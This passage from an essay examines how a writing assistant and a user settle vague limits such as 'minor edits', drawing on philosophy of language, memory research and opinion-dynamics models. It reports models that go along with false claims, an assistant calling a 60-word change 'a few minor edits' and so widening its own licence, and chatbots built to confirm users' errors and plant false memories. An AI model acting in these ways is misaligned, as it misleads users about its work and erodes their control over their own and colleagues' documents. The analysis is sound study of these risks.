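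The reply is right about those cases, but it doesn't help when Monday's standard was open. If the limit could have been anywhere between 10 and 200, the original meaning of the instruction doesn't determine whether 60 words were allowed. Something else has to settle it, and a report that the user accepted is an obvious candidate. On Ball's view, discussed earlier, what the parties eventually agree on even settles what the instruction meant all along. (A user who privately meant 20 could insist that this was the original meaning, but it is doubtful that a limit nobody else could know about was part of the instruction.)

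The reply also applies only to old instructions. Suppose the user reads the report and writes, "Great, now do the appendix. Minor edits only, like before." The user has every right to give this instruction, but its standard comes from the assistant's report. If "before" means the edits that changed 60 words, the user has authorised edits of about that size, perhaps without knowing how large they were. This seems the most likely way for an assistant's choice of words to expand what it is allowed to do. It doesn't require any instruction to change its meaning or the assistant to claim any authority.

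A user may also choose to follow the assistant's usage. In an example from Bolinger and Sandgren, someone with rheumatoid pain says they have arthritis in their thigh. They use "arthritis" to mean whatever doctors mean by it, so they correct themselves when their doctor explains that the word applies only to joints. A user who assumes that the assistant knows how professional editors use "minor edit" might defer to it in the same way. "Minor edit" in their instruction would then mean what editors mean by it, and the user would have little reason to complain if editors called 60 changed words minor. They could still complain if the assistant had got the editors' usage wrong.

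An assistant can also defer to the user, and for boundary terms that seems better. Bolinger and Sandgren describe a botanist, Gus, who tells his neighbours that his brownies contain nuts. He knows that peanuts aren't nuts in the botanical sense, but he uses the word as his neighbours do so that they will understand what they are about to eat. An assistant could likewise use "minor" as the user does, whatever it knows about editing. Bolinger and Sandgren add that when someone corrects a speaker who defers, the speaker takes back the earlier statement and uses the word differently from then on. An assistant that apologises for calling a 60-word change minor and then changes another 60 words has taken back the statement without changing how it uses the word.

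Lewis's general formula for accommodation allows further conditions, so one could add one for boundary terms. The standard would loosen only if the person whose work the word protects explicitly agreed, much as only the master can extend a permission. If the assistant reported "a few minor edits" and the user didn't reply, the assistant would have to treat the limit as no higher than before. It would therefore ask more questions, which some users would find tiresome. The rule would also have to say whose agreement counts when a user asks for changes to a colleague's report, because the user gives the instructions but the colleague wrote the text.

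### Who objects

Accommodation depends on nobody objecting, so it matters how readily each party objects. Researchers have mostly studied whether language models object to what users say. The experiments below covered facts, conversational habits and style, but none measured what standard the parties used for a vague word.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models questions in German that took a false claim about a political party for granted. One question was whether voters resented that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls between EU states, although the party did favour them. A model from Meta's Llama family replied that many voters had been angry about this. GPT-4o went along with the false claim in 41.4% of its answers and rejected it in 38.1%; the rest were unclear. A small Mistral model went along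 with it in 64.1% of its answers and rejected it in 10.4%.

Lack of knowledge explained only part of the problem. The researchers also asked directly about each fact six times. Even when GPT-4o answered correctly every time, it rejected the false claim in all three attempts for only about 53% of the loaded questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may reproduce a human habit of avoiding disagreement to spare the other person embarrassment.

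Those models date from 2024. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. They turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Models that reasoned before answering were somewhat more accurate overall, but they still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, and between 37% and 70% when the request was most insistent. In some of these cases the model may have been obeying the user, who had asked for an article that supported the claim.

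The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of these cases, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. Such a doubt doesn't count as an objection if it never reaches the user, who will think the model accepts the claim.

The implications of these results for vague standards are unclear. A political party either supports border controls or doesn't, and a model can know which. But if a user calls a 150-word rewrite "just a minor edit", the model has no fact to cite against that description. That could make models even less likely to object. But "How much may I change?" is easier to say than "You are wrong", because it doesn't embarrass anyone.

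How readily a model gives way also depends on where a claim seems to come from. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions along with a note supporting a wrong answer. One version of the note attributed the answer to "the verified source", and the other came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Seven of the models changed between 45% and 88% of their previously correct answers when the note cited the verified source. Most models gave way more to the source than to the user, but the open-weight model OLMo-2 responded similarly to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

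In three models whose internal activity they could examine, Kumar and Chopra found that the two tendencies were partly separate. They identified and removed the pattern of activity associated with each kind of note. Removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the wrong source by between 64 and 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. So a model trained to resist pressure from its users may still accept claims from any document labeled as verified.

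If the same were true of standards, a file headed "Verified house style" that counted 100 changed words as minor might influence the writing assistant more than anything the user said. That would be reasonable if the file were the user's own style guide, but not if it were a page the assistant found online. Kumar and Chopra tested only questions with right and wrong answers, so it isn't known whether this happens with words like "minor".

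An assistant can avoid an unwanted shift by asking what the user means before it acts. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often models do this. They took conversations in which a person was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation, and had models write that person's next message. The models were on average 77.5% less likely than the people to ask a clarifying or follow-up question or to signal that they had understood. GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions in two of the three settings. People also asked few, with clarifying questions making up between 3% and 4% of their messages in teaching and emotional support, and a far smaller share in the requests for donations.

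These figures describe models that are now several generations old, but Shaikh and colleagues' finding about training may be more lasting. Training a model on people's preferences between answers made it less likely to check its understanding. A rater who compares two single replies may well prefer the one that gets on with the task, even if a question would have led to a better result. Telling GPT-3.5 to check more often didn't fully solve the problem. In the emotional support conversations, it then asked more follow-up questions than people did, but clarifying questions still made up only about 1% of its messages.

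A model that repeats a user's words can also seem to share the user's standard when it doesn't. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models continue everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and compared their replies with the originals. "Accommodate" here means adapting one's style to the other speaker, which is different from Lewis's sense. The models generally adapted, and in 79% of the comparisons they reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than people had. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do so less. An assistant that repeats the user's phrase "minor edits" may therefore seem to agree with the user even when the two would count quite different changes as minor.

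In the case of the 60 words, the user would have to object. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which people tried to spare robots' feelings, although a robot has no dignity to protect. The students who left their conversations with BlenderBot often did so without saying what was wrong, which also suggests that users may not complain when something bothers them.

Researchers could test whether an assistant's wording moves a user's standard by showing two groups the same document with the same 60 changed words. One group would read the report "I changed 60 words" and the other "I made a few minor edits". Both groups would then decide whether a further change of 80 words was minor. If more people in the second group said yes, the word "minor" would have loosened their standard, since everyone had seen the same changes. The researchers could then repeat the test with people who had read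 only the report, where those told of "a few minor edits" might think that the assistant had changed far fewer than 60 words.

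## What each party remembers of the conversation

Suppose the user writes early in a long chat, "Minor edits only, meaning under 20 words." The assistant can apply this limit to a later edit only if it still has that sentence or a faithful record of it. To complain about a breach, the user must remember setting the limit or look it up.

### Exact text and gist

As long as the chat fits in the context window, the model receives the full sentence about 20 words at the fortieth message, just as it did at the first.

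People remember only a small part of a conversation. Psychologists measure this by recording a conversation, dividing it into "idea units" (the smallest pieces of meaning that convey information or feeling), and counting how many a participant can report later. *How We Remember Conversation* (Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, 2018) reviews this research. In a 1984 study by Stafford and Daly, 128 people recalled on average the gist of 10% of the idea units from a seven-minute conversation that had ended five minutes earlier. Individual recall ranged from nothing to 40%. Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) also found recall of about 10% straight after a conversation, and 4% a month later.

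Some newer figures are higher. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, studied groups of three people in which two talked for five minutes while the third played computer chess within earshot. Everyone later watched a 20-minute video and then wrote down as much as they could. They recalled about 30% of what they had said themselves, 23% of what their partner had said to them and 12% of what they had overheard. (Most studies find that people remember their own remarks better than their partner's, but a few find no difference or the reverse.)

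People also remember mostly the gist of a conversation. Hope, Gabbert and colleagues (2019), in *Who said what and when*, note that people very rarely report exact words when they recall a conversation freely. They remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than mundane ones like "under 20 words". A week later, the user may remember only that they asked the assistant to go easy on the report.

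Some of what people do report is wrong. In one study that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe, only 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. One common error was to remember an inference as something the partner had said. People also sometimes remember another person's remark as their own. So a user who only thought "about 20 words" might remember saying it, and another user might believe that the assistant's limit of 100 was their own idea.

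When two people argue about what they agreed, both rely on similarly poor memories. Vanderbilt University (2023) describes a study of 21 pairs in which one partner wrote notes straight after the conversation. Those notes contained only 24% of the idea units, and a week later the two partners had only 4.7% of the details in common. In a dispute between a user and an AI assistant, the assistant has the whole text. A user who relies on memory will usually lose an argument about what they said, or concede without a dispute.

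The user can scroll up and reread, which can bring back more than the words themselves. In *Conversational memory employing cued and free recall*, people recalled about five times as much of a conversation when they had cues. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite evidence that people can distinguish someone's exact words from a paraphrase, so a user may notice if the assistant misquotes them.

### Having the text and using it

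A sentence can be in the context window and still have little effect on what the model does. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took tasks that models could do from a single instruction and split each instruction into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asked only how long it would take a boy called Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages added that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes.

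The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and database queries. When the user gave the instruction over several turns, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model had all of it at the start, and it fell even in conversations of two turns. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but their results varied much more from one run to the next. They tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too early and then keep relying on it after the user had supplied the details.

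The same thing could happen with edits. If a user first writes "Tidy up this report" and gives the 20-word limit two messages later, the assistant may already have produced a draft with 60 changed words. Both the limit and the draft are then in the context window, but Laban and colleagues' results suggest that the draft may have too much influence. In that case, the assistant's perfect record of the conversation is of little use to either party. A user can reduce the risk by stating the limit in the first message.

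These experiments used tasks whose answers a program could score, and the simulated users never changed their minds. Laban and colleagues think their setup was easier than real conversation, because the user always supplied everything the model needed.

A newer paper, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), instead attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to intend. In its tests, a method aimed at this gap made the drop much smaller. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models still do worse over many turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small open models that received each task in pieces to match copies of themselves that saw the whole task in one message. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.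 So the weakness probably comes from how developers train models and may not last.

### When the chat outgrows the window

Some applications drop the oldest messages. Others replace them with a summary, which the model usually writes. The model then has only the summary to rely on for that part of the conversation, and the user often doesn't get to see it.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick warn that summaries lose nuance and that models may show "compression bias", which means giving priority to information that matters less to the user. Suppose the user's early messages said, "Minor edits only, meaning under 20 words. She's attached to her wording." After two hours of other work, the summary reads, "User asked for minor edits to a colleague's report." A check for errors would find nothing false in this summary, but it omits the user's definition of "minor", which had ruled out every limit above 20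 words. In Barker's terms, the omission undoes the sharpening, because "minor" could again mean any of those higher limits.

Qualifications are easy to lose in a summary because the sentence still makes sense without them. Precise wording doesn't fully protect the user either, because a summary can turn "Change no more than 20 words" into "Keep changes light."

A summary might also keep a note of finished work, such as "Made minor edits to section 2 (60 words)", but omit the user's limit. The only figure for "minor" would then be the assistant's own, and the assistant, or a new session that starts from the same summary, could follow it in good faith.

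The user's screen shows none of this. The sentence setting the 20-word limit is still there, so the user sees no reason to repeat it. At this stage the user has the better record and can prove what they said, whichever record one considers authoritative. But they will probably check it only after the assistant has changed too much. Repeating the limit just before each large edit is tedious but works better.

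### Notes that outlast the chat

In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark distinguishes two kinds of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same culture or profession, so strangers can share it. Personal common ground comes from experiences with particular people. An assistant without stored notes starts each chat with only something like communal common ground. It may know how editors generally use "minor edit", but not that this user once limited minor edits to 20 words.

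The main products now carry some personal information from one chat to the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" combines details from many chats, including some the user never asked it to remember. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear below a reply. OpenAI warns that both may be incomplete. What ChatGPT retains from past chats can change over time, so OpenAI advises users to save anything it should always remember.

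Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can open, edit or delete each topic, and Anthropic says the list shows everything Claude remembers about them. On paid plans, users can also ask Claude to search their past chats. Google's Gemini can refer to past chats too, and *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to save facts and preferences, either in the settings or by asking Gemini to remember them.

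In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved note can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. Google says users who want to remove something Gemini remembered from a connected app have to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app. A leftover note can be a problem when it records a vague standard. If "Prefers minor edits" survives but the exchange that explained "minor" is gone, neither party can look up what the user meant.

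An assistant may not follow a note it has saved. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for adhering to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Despite this improvement, a user who has saved a 20-word limit should still check the edits.

On balance, stored notes favor the assistant when a dispute is about something said months ago, because the user will have forgotten most of it. But the user has the advantage of knowing what the note was for. For example, the user knows that a limit applied to one colleague's sensitive report, while the note may record only a number.

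### Remembering too little or too much

Sterken and Kirkpatrick present the choice of how much to remember as a dilemma. An assistant that remembers too little contradicts and repeats itself, and loses track of what the user wants. But if it remembers too much, it may mix contexts that should stay separate. In one of their examples, a customer asks about a software bug and later about a bill, and the assistant answers the billing question with troubleshooting steps. In another, an AI companion that once discussed philosophy with a user inserts philosophical ideas into a conversation about a vacation.

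When an assistant forgets what a user meant by a vague word like "minor", it goes back to the model's default meaning in every new chat. But if it remembers too much, it applies a standard for one kind of document to another. A 20-word limit on changes makes sense for a colleague's finished report but would make the assistant nearly useless on the user's own rough draft. It would be worse if the assistant changed 200 words of the colleague's report because the user had called that minor in the draft. A note about what the user meant is therefore safe to reuse only if it records what kind of document it was about.

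In 2025, Sterken and Kirkpatrick wrote that language models "lack persistent memory that goes beyond the context", and that an AI companion might therefore lose track of a user's preferences. This is still true of a model on its own, but the main products now have persistent memory. According to Syracuse University, Claude's memory was released to all users in March 2026. The memory pages of ChatGPT and Claude also provide some of the openness about context that Sterken and Kirkpatrick asked for. They show what the system has stored about the user, but not how it will interpret a word like "minor".

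Products have begun to address the other half of the dilemma too. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT has a setting that keeps a project's chats apart from all others. OpenAI's guidance against using information merely because it is available has a similar aim. This separation helps only if users sort their work into projects, and even then two documents in the same project can need different standards.

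The dilemma remains, as does Sterken and Kirkpatrick's point that enlarging a model's context window doesn't identify which parts of a long conversation matter most. Their comparison with people is less convincing. They say that human speakers remember their past statements and adjust to them. That is true over a few minutes, but it is hard to square with people recalling a tenth of a conversation. People face the same dilemma and mostly err by forgetting. Friends who meet again after a month usually manage because each knows the other has forgotten a lot, so they remind each other. An assistant could do the same by beginning with "Last time you wanted changes under 20 words. Does that apply here?"

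### What a chatbot can do to the user's memory

The assistant can also change what the user remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery, which they could not pause. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The questions came in a survey, from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce their answers, including wrong ones.

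The test counted how many of the five false details each person accepted:

| Condition | False memories straight after | False memories one week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the survey, so the chat format alone seems to have made little difference. False memories increased when the chatbot confirmed people's errors and elaborated on them. After a week the other groups had partly caught up, especially the group that had seen no misleading questions. But people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than that group was.

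A follow-up, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), compared conversation with reading. Its 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They then did nothing more, read an AI-written summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some of the summaries and chatbots were honest, and others mixed in false details. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, reports that each of the five groups had 36 people, who then answered 15 questions, five of them about the false details. The people who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. According to the study's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was small enough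 to be due to chance.

The researchers designed these chatbots to mislead, unlike ordinary assistants. The experiments also tested memory of a video and of articles, not of what people had agreed with the chatbot. Still, an effect like the one in the first experiment could occur in editing. A user who half remembers allowing larger changes might say so, and an assistant that tends to agree might reply, "Yes, you said that anything under 100 words was fine," and add a plausible reason. The user would then be surer of something that never happened. The false memory would favor the assistant, or whoever gains from the looser limit, even if the model didn't intend it.

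### When a transcript protects the user

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Clark and the psychologist Susan Brennan pointed out that media differ in what they let people do to make sure they understand each other. One difference is reviewability, or whether people can go back over earlier messages, as they can with letters and typed messages but not with speech. Chan and colleagues' witnesses had to answer from memory, whereas a user in a typed chat can scroll up to check whether they mentioned 100 words.

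The transcript protects the user only if they stated the limit, the transcript still exists and they think to check it. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a user who is confident in a false memory has no reason to check. If the user never stated a limit, the transcript helps the assistant by showing that.

Spoken conversations give the user less protection. A user who agrees to "minor edits" aloud while driving remembers only the gist until they can open a written record, if the product keeps one. Google lets users ask Gemini in a text chat about an earlier conversation in Gemini Live, its spoken mode. This is convenient, but a user who doesn't check the answer is relying on the other party's account of what they agreed.

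Users can also gain from the assistant's forgetting. Once the early messages have left the context window, a user can write, "As we agreed, you may rewrite whole paragraphs," and the assistant may have nothing to check this against. The user may be lying or may misremember. This would hardly matter if the report were the user's own, since they could grant the permission now. If the report is a colleague's, the assistant would do better to search the earlier chat if it can, or to ask the user to confirm that the colleague has agreed.

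The colleague has no memory of the chat because she wasn't in it. The user can send her the transcript, but it may not explain everything the assistant did. OpenAI omits the list of remembered sources below the replies from shared ChatGPT links, for example. She could read the request for "minor edits" and the assistant's report without learning that a note from an earlier chat had influenced how many of her words the assistant changed.

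## Whether talking to millions of people lets an AI fix vague standards

The assistant that argued with the user over one report also edits documents for many other people, and each of them has to settle with it what "minor" means. Legal scholars have studied a similar imbalance in the courts, where an insurer may defend thousands of claims while each claimant sues once.

### Repeat players in court

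The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this imbalance in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He divided the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters", who rarely deal with the legal system, and "repeat players", who deal with it all the time. An injured driver who sues an insurer needs to win one case. The insurer cares about its overall results over many years, so it can accept losing some cases, and it knows from experience how similar ones tend to go.

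The insurer can also "play for rules". A ruling in one case affects how courts decide later ones, so the insurer can settle claims that might set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. The driver has no reason to turn down a generous settlement for the sake of a rule they will never need again. Over the years, the rulings may come to favour the insurer even if every judge is impartial.

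Scholars dispute how much repeat play matters in practice. Repeat players also tend to be richer, and *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, a commentary Cambridge University Press put online in 2024, separates Galanter's prediction that rich parties do better from the explanation that they are more often repeat players. In *A Classic at 25*, written 25 years after Galanter's article, Lempert thought nobody had yet shown that repeat play is important in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead there. Research on the courts therefore offers a plausible mechanism to look for in AI systems, but little proof that it works.

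### Which party is the repeat player

An assistant without stored notes starts each chat afresh, so a single chat hardly counts as a repeat player. But the model's weights persist across chats. If training has made a model tend to count 100 changed words as minor, it will have that tendency with every user until the AI developer changes or replaces it. The developer also persists, and can learn from use, for example from ratings and complaints. A deployer with many customers is in a similar position on a smaller scale.

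The AI developer is the closest match to Galanter's insurer, and it can play for rules more easily because it sets the default itself, while the insurer has to wait for a judge to adopt the rule it wants. But chats don't create precedents, so one user letting a 60-word change pass doesn't oblige the next user to accept one.

Training can produce something like a precedent, though. Suppose a developer trains its next model on edits that users accepted without complaint. Some of those users never opened the file, but their silence would still help determine how the next model interprets "minor". The developer also chooses which chats to train on, much as the insurer chooses which claims to fight.

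Many users return to an assistant every day, so they are repeat players in a way. But a user who insists on 20 words mostly affects their own documents, while a developer's default affects everyone's.

This matters even if nobody at the company wants a loose standard. A developer might deliberately keep to 100 words because it expects users to adapt, or it might never have thought about the word.

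### A reputation for not giving way

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) presents a well-known result in game theory about deliberately holding to a position. One long-run player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing everything that happened before. The long-run player would most like to commit to a particular strategy, called the Stackelberg strategy, before the opponent chooses. It can't, because both sides choose at the same time. But if opponents think there is any chance that it will always play this strategy, a sufficiently patient player can get nearly as much as if it had committed.

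As an illustration, suppose a task goes well only if the user and the AI apply the same limit for "minor". The developer prefers 100 words, perhaps because the assistant then interrupts less often, and the user prefers 20. They score as follows:

| | AI uses 100 | AI uses 20 |
|---|---|---|
| User uses 100 | Developer 3, user 1 | Nothing for either |
| User uses 20 | Nothing for either | Developer 1, user 3 |

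A user who knew the AI would use 100 would go along with it, since one point is better than none, but a user who is unsure goes along only if they think there is at least a 75% chance that it will use 100.

Suppose users start by giving a 1% chance that this AI is the kind that always uses 100. A user who holds out must think the AI is at most 75% likely to use 100. If it then uses 100 anyway, later users should multiply their estimate by at least 4/3, because an AI of the fixed kind was certain to do this. Since the estimate starts at 1% and can't exceed 100%, at most 16 users can hold out before everyone else goes along. A developer that expects millions more users, and values them nearly as much as today's, would lose little from 16 failures.

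This result depends on the small doubt about the long-run player's motives. In *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, Manea contrasts it with an earlier result, in which everyone is certain about those motives and the theory allows a wide range of outcomes, including some that are much worse for that player.

Only some of the assumptions fit AI systems well. Users have good reason to suspect that an AI won't change its standard, because its weights stay the same however much they argue. But users don't see one another's chats, apart from what people post or report. A deployer that hides a 100-word limit in its system prompt can't build a reputation for enforcing it, because users don't know it exists. Users also return, so some may find it worthwhile to hold out now for better edits later.

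According to the journal's abstract, Fudenberg and Levine's result needs changing when the two sides don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same to an observer. For example, if users always write "Change no more than 20 words", they never find out how the AI would have read "minor". An AI that reads "minor" as at most 100 words and one that reads it as at most 20 behave identically in those chats, so neither gets a reputation for how it reads the word.

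A patient developer might also prefer a strict standard. If its income depends on people trusting it with their colleagues' work, it may most want a reputation for stopping an edit at 20 words and asking. That would help users, because the developer would have a reason to keep to the standard even when a larger edit would be convenient.

### The side that moves less

One party can also end up setting the standard simply by adjusting less than the other. The numbers here are an illustration, not data. The user's limit for a minor edit starts at 20 changed words and the AI's at 100. In each round, the user moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI's current limit, and the AI moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the user's. They settle at:

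(*b* × 20 + *a* × 100) / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, they meet at 60. If the user closes a tenth of the gap in each round and the AI closes a hundredth, they meet at about 93:

| Round | User's limit | AI's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 28 | 99 |
| 10 | 70 | 95 |
| 20 | 86 | 93 |
| 50 | 93 | 93 |

The formula works because *b* times the user's limit plus *a* times the AI's limit stays the same from round to round. The user's move adds as much to this total as the AI's move takes away. The limit they meet at therefore depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If both sides adjust twice as fast, they reach the same limit sooner.

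Models often yield to their users within a conversation, but over many conversations the user can still drift toward the model's default. Unless the product saves a note, each new chat starts from that default again, while the user remembers at least something of the last one. Suppose the user's limit starts at 20 words and the AI's at 100, and in each chat the AI closes nine tenths of the gap and the user one tenth. They finish the first chat at 28 words. In the second, the user starts at 28 and the AI is back at 100, so they finish at about 35. After 20 chats the user's limit is above 90.

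A saved note defining "minor" as "under 20 words" would prevent this, because the AI would start the next chat from the user's limit. The default would then matter mainly for new users and those who never state a limit. The illustration also depends on users continuing to shift their limits. Someone who has proofread for twenty years may not shift at all, so the only change would be the AI's concessions in each chat.

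### Many users and rival AIs

People also learn what "minor" means from each other. Mathematical models of opinion can include this by having each person average the views of everyone they listen to. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, studied such a model with "stubborn" agents, who give extra weight to their initial opinion or never change it.

If nobody is stubborn, everyone eventually agrees, and each agent's influence on the result is proportional to its number of contacts. Suppose every user starts at 20 words and listens equally to eight other people and an AI. The AI starts at 100 and listens to all of its users. It accounts for a tenth of all contacts in the network, so everyone settles at 28 words. The result is the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. Talking to millions of people doesn't by itself let an AI fix the standard, because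 those people also talk to each other and the AI listens to them.

The outcome is different if the AI is stubborn, meaning that it never changes its own standard. Ghaderi and Srikant proved that once some agents are stubborn, the starting opinions of all the others eventually stop affecting the result. If there is only one stubborn agent, everyone eventually adopts its opinion. In the example, all users would end up at 100 words, even though eight of the nine voices each user hears are people who started at 20. Learning from other people slows the change but can't stop it, since those people are changing too.

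An AI can't pull users all the way to its own standard if they keep giving some weight to their original views. If each user starts at 20 and gives that number as much weight as the AI's 100, they all settle at 60, however much they talk to each other.

In a network where everybody listens to everybody, one completely stubborn person needs a time roughly proportional to the number of people to bring the rest round, because each of them hears that person as one voice among many. An AI that every user consults is one voice in nine for each of them, so it would bring users from 20 words to about 92 in 20 rounds, whether there were a hundred of them or a hundred million.

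The pattern doesn't require everyone to behave alike. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions, people's final opinions depend only on the shape of the network and on who the stubborn agents are, not on how quickly each person updates. On Twitter networks of tens of thousands of people, a small number of stubborn agents could noticeably shift the final opinions.

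Users can also choose between AIs. Suppose half of them use an AI with a fixed limit of 100 words, half use one with a fixed limit of 40, and each user's eight human contacts are split evenly between the two groups. The first group settles at about 73 words and the second at about 67. Competition lowers the standard, but only towards the lower of the two companies' limits, and the users' original standard of 20 disappears. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) derives the exact conditions under which competing bots cancel each other out. In its model, a single bot has to exceed a certain strength before it shifts the network at all.

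Rival AIs also have to differ for competition to help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. The families tended to push posts in similar directions, which the researchers suggest may reflect training on much the same internet text. If the models have also learned similar interpretations of "minor", a user who switches to a competitor may find the same limit.

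Simulated populations of language models give mixed support to these theories. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), stubborn camps at the two extremes kept their opinions and the more pliable models settled between them, much as the mathematics predicts. But in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement. When they made up a tenth of the population, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for one small model, while average opinion moved little. The fall was much smaller for two other models. If people reacted the same way, a fixed AI standard might make them disagree more about what "minor" means, without getting them to adopt 100.

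### How conventions and vocabulary spread

Experiments with people show that a way of speaking can spread from pairs to a whole community. The psychologists Simon Garrod and Gwyneth Doherty (1994) had pairs of players describe positions in a maze to each other as part of a game. Players who kept changing partners within the same group came to share one way of describing the maze, although nobody had proposed it to the group.

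Language models can also form shared conventions without people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each copy chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if its partner chose the same one and losing points otherwise. It could see its last five rounds but didn't know that it belonged to a population. The whole population settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

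Populations could favour one letter even when single copies had no preference. With only the letters Q and M available, copies of Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time in their first round. By the third round they chose M 56% of the time, and populations came to favour it. Tests of single exchanges would have missed this. Likewise, a developer might check how a model reads "minor" in isolated chats and find nothing odd, while assistants that edit each other's work come to prefer one reading.

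Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always gave the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these copies had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn a convention. They cite experiments with people in which about 25% was enough.

These models are old, and choosing a letter differs from choosing a limit. Two players who choose Q and M fail completely, so each has a strong reason to switch, but two people whose limits for "minor" are 20 and 30 words will agree about most edits and may never notice the difference. A vague standard is therefore more likely to shift gradually than to change suddenly. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, where opinions lie on a scale, the average moved smoothly as the committed minority grew from 5% to 40%.

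There is good evidence that people pick up words from AI systems. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed more than 800,000 podcast episodes that contained unscripted speech. By the second year after ChatGPT's release, speakers in science and technology podcasts were using "delve", a word ChatGPT used often, about 44% more than the researchers would otherwise have expected. They estimated the expected use from words that had followed a similar path before the release.

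In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several things, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%.

More encouragingly, use of "delve" began to fall around the middle of 2024 and ended up below the expected level. The fall coincided with the release of a newer model and with growing public awareness that the word was a sign of AI writing. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites similar findings from academic writing, where use of several telltale words dropped sharply once people recognised them, but use of "significant" kept rising.

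People can avoid "delve" because they can see it. A change in what counts as "minor" is not visible in the wording, because people keep using the same word but apply it to larger edits. So even if the public quickly rejects AI vocabulary, it may not reject an AI's standards.

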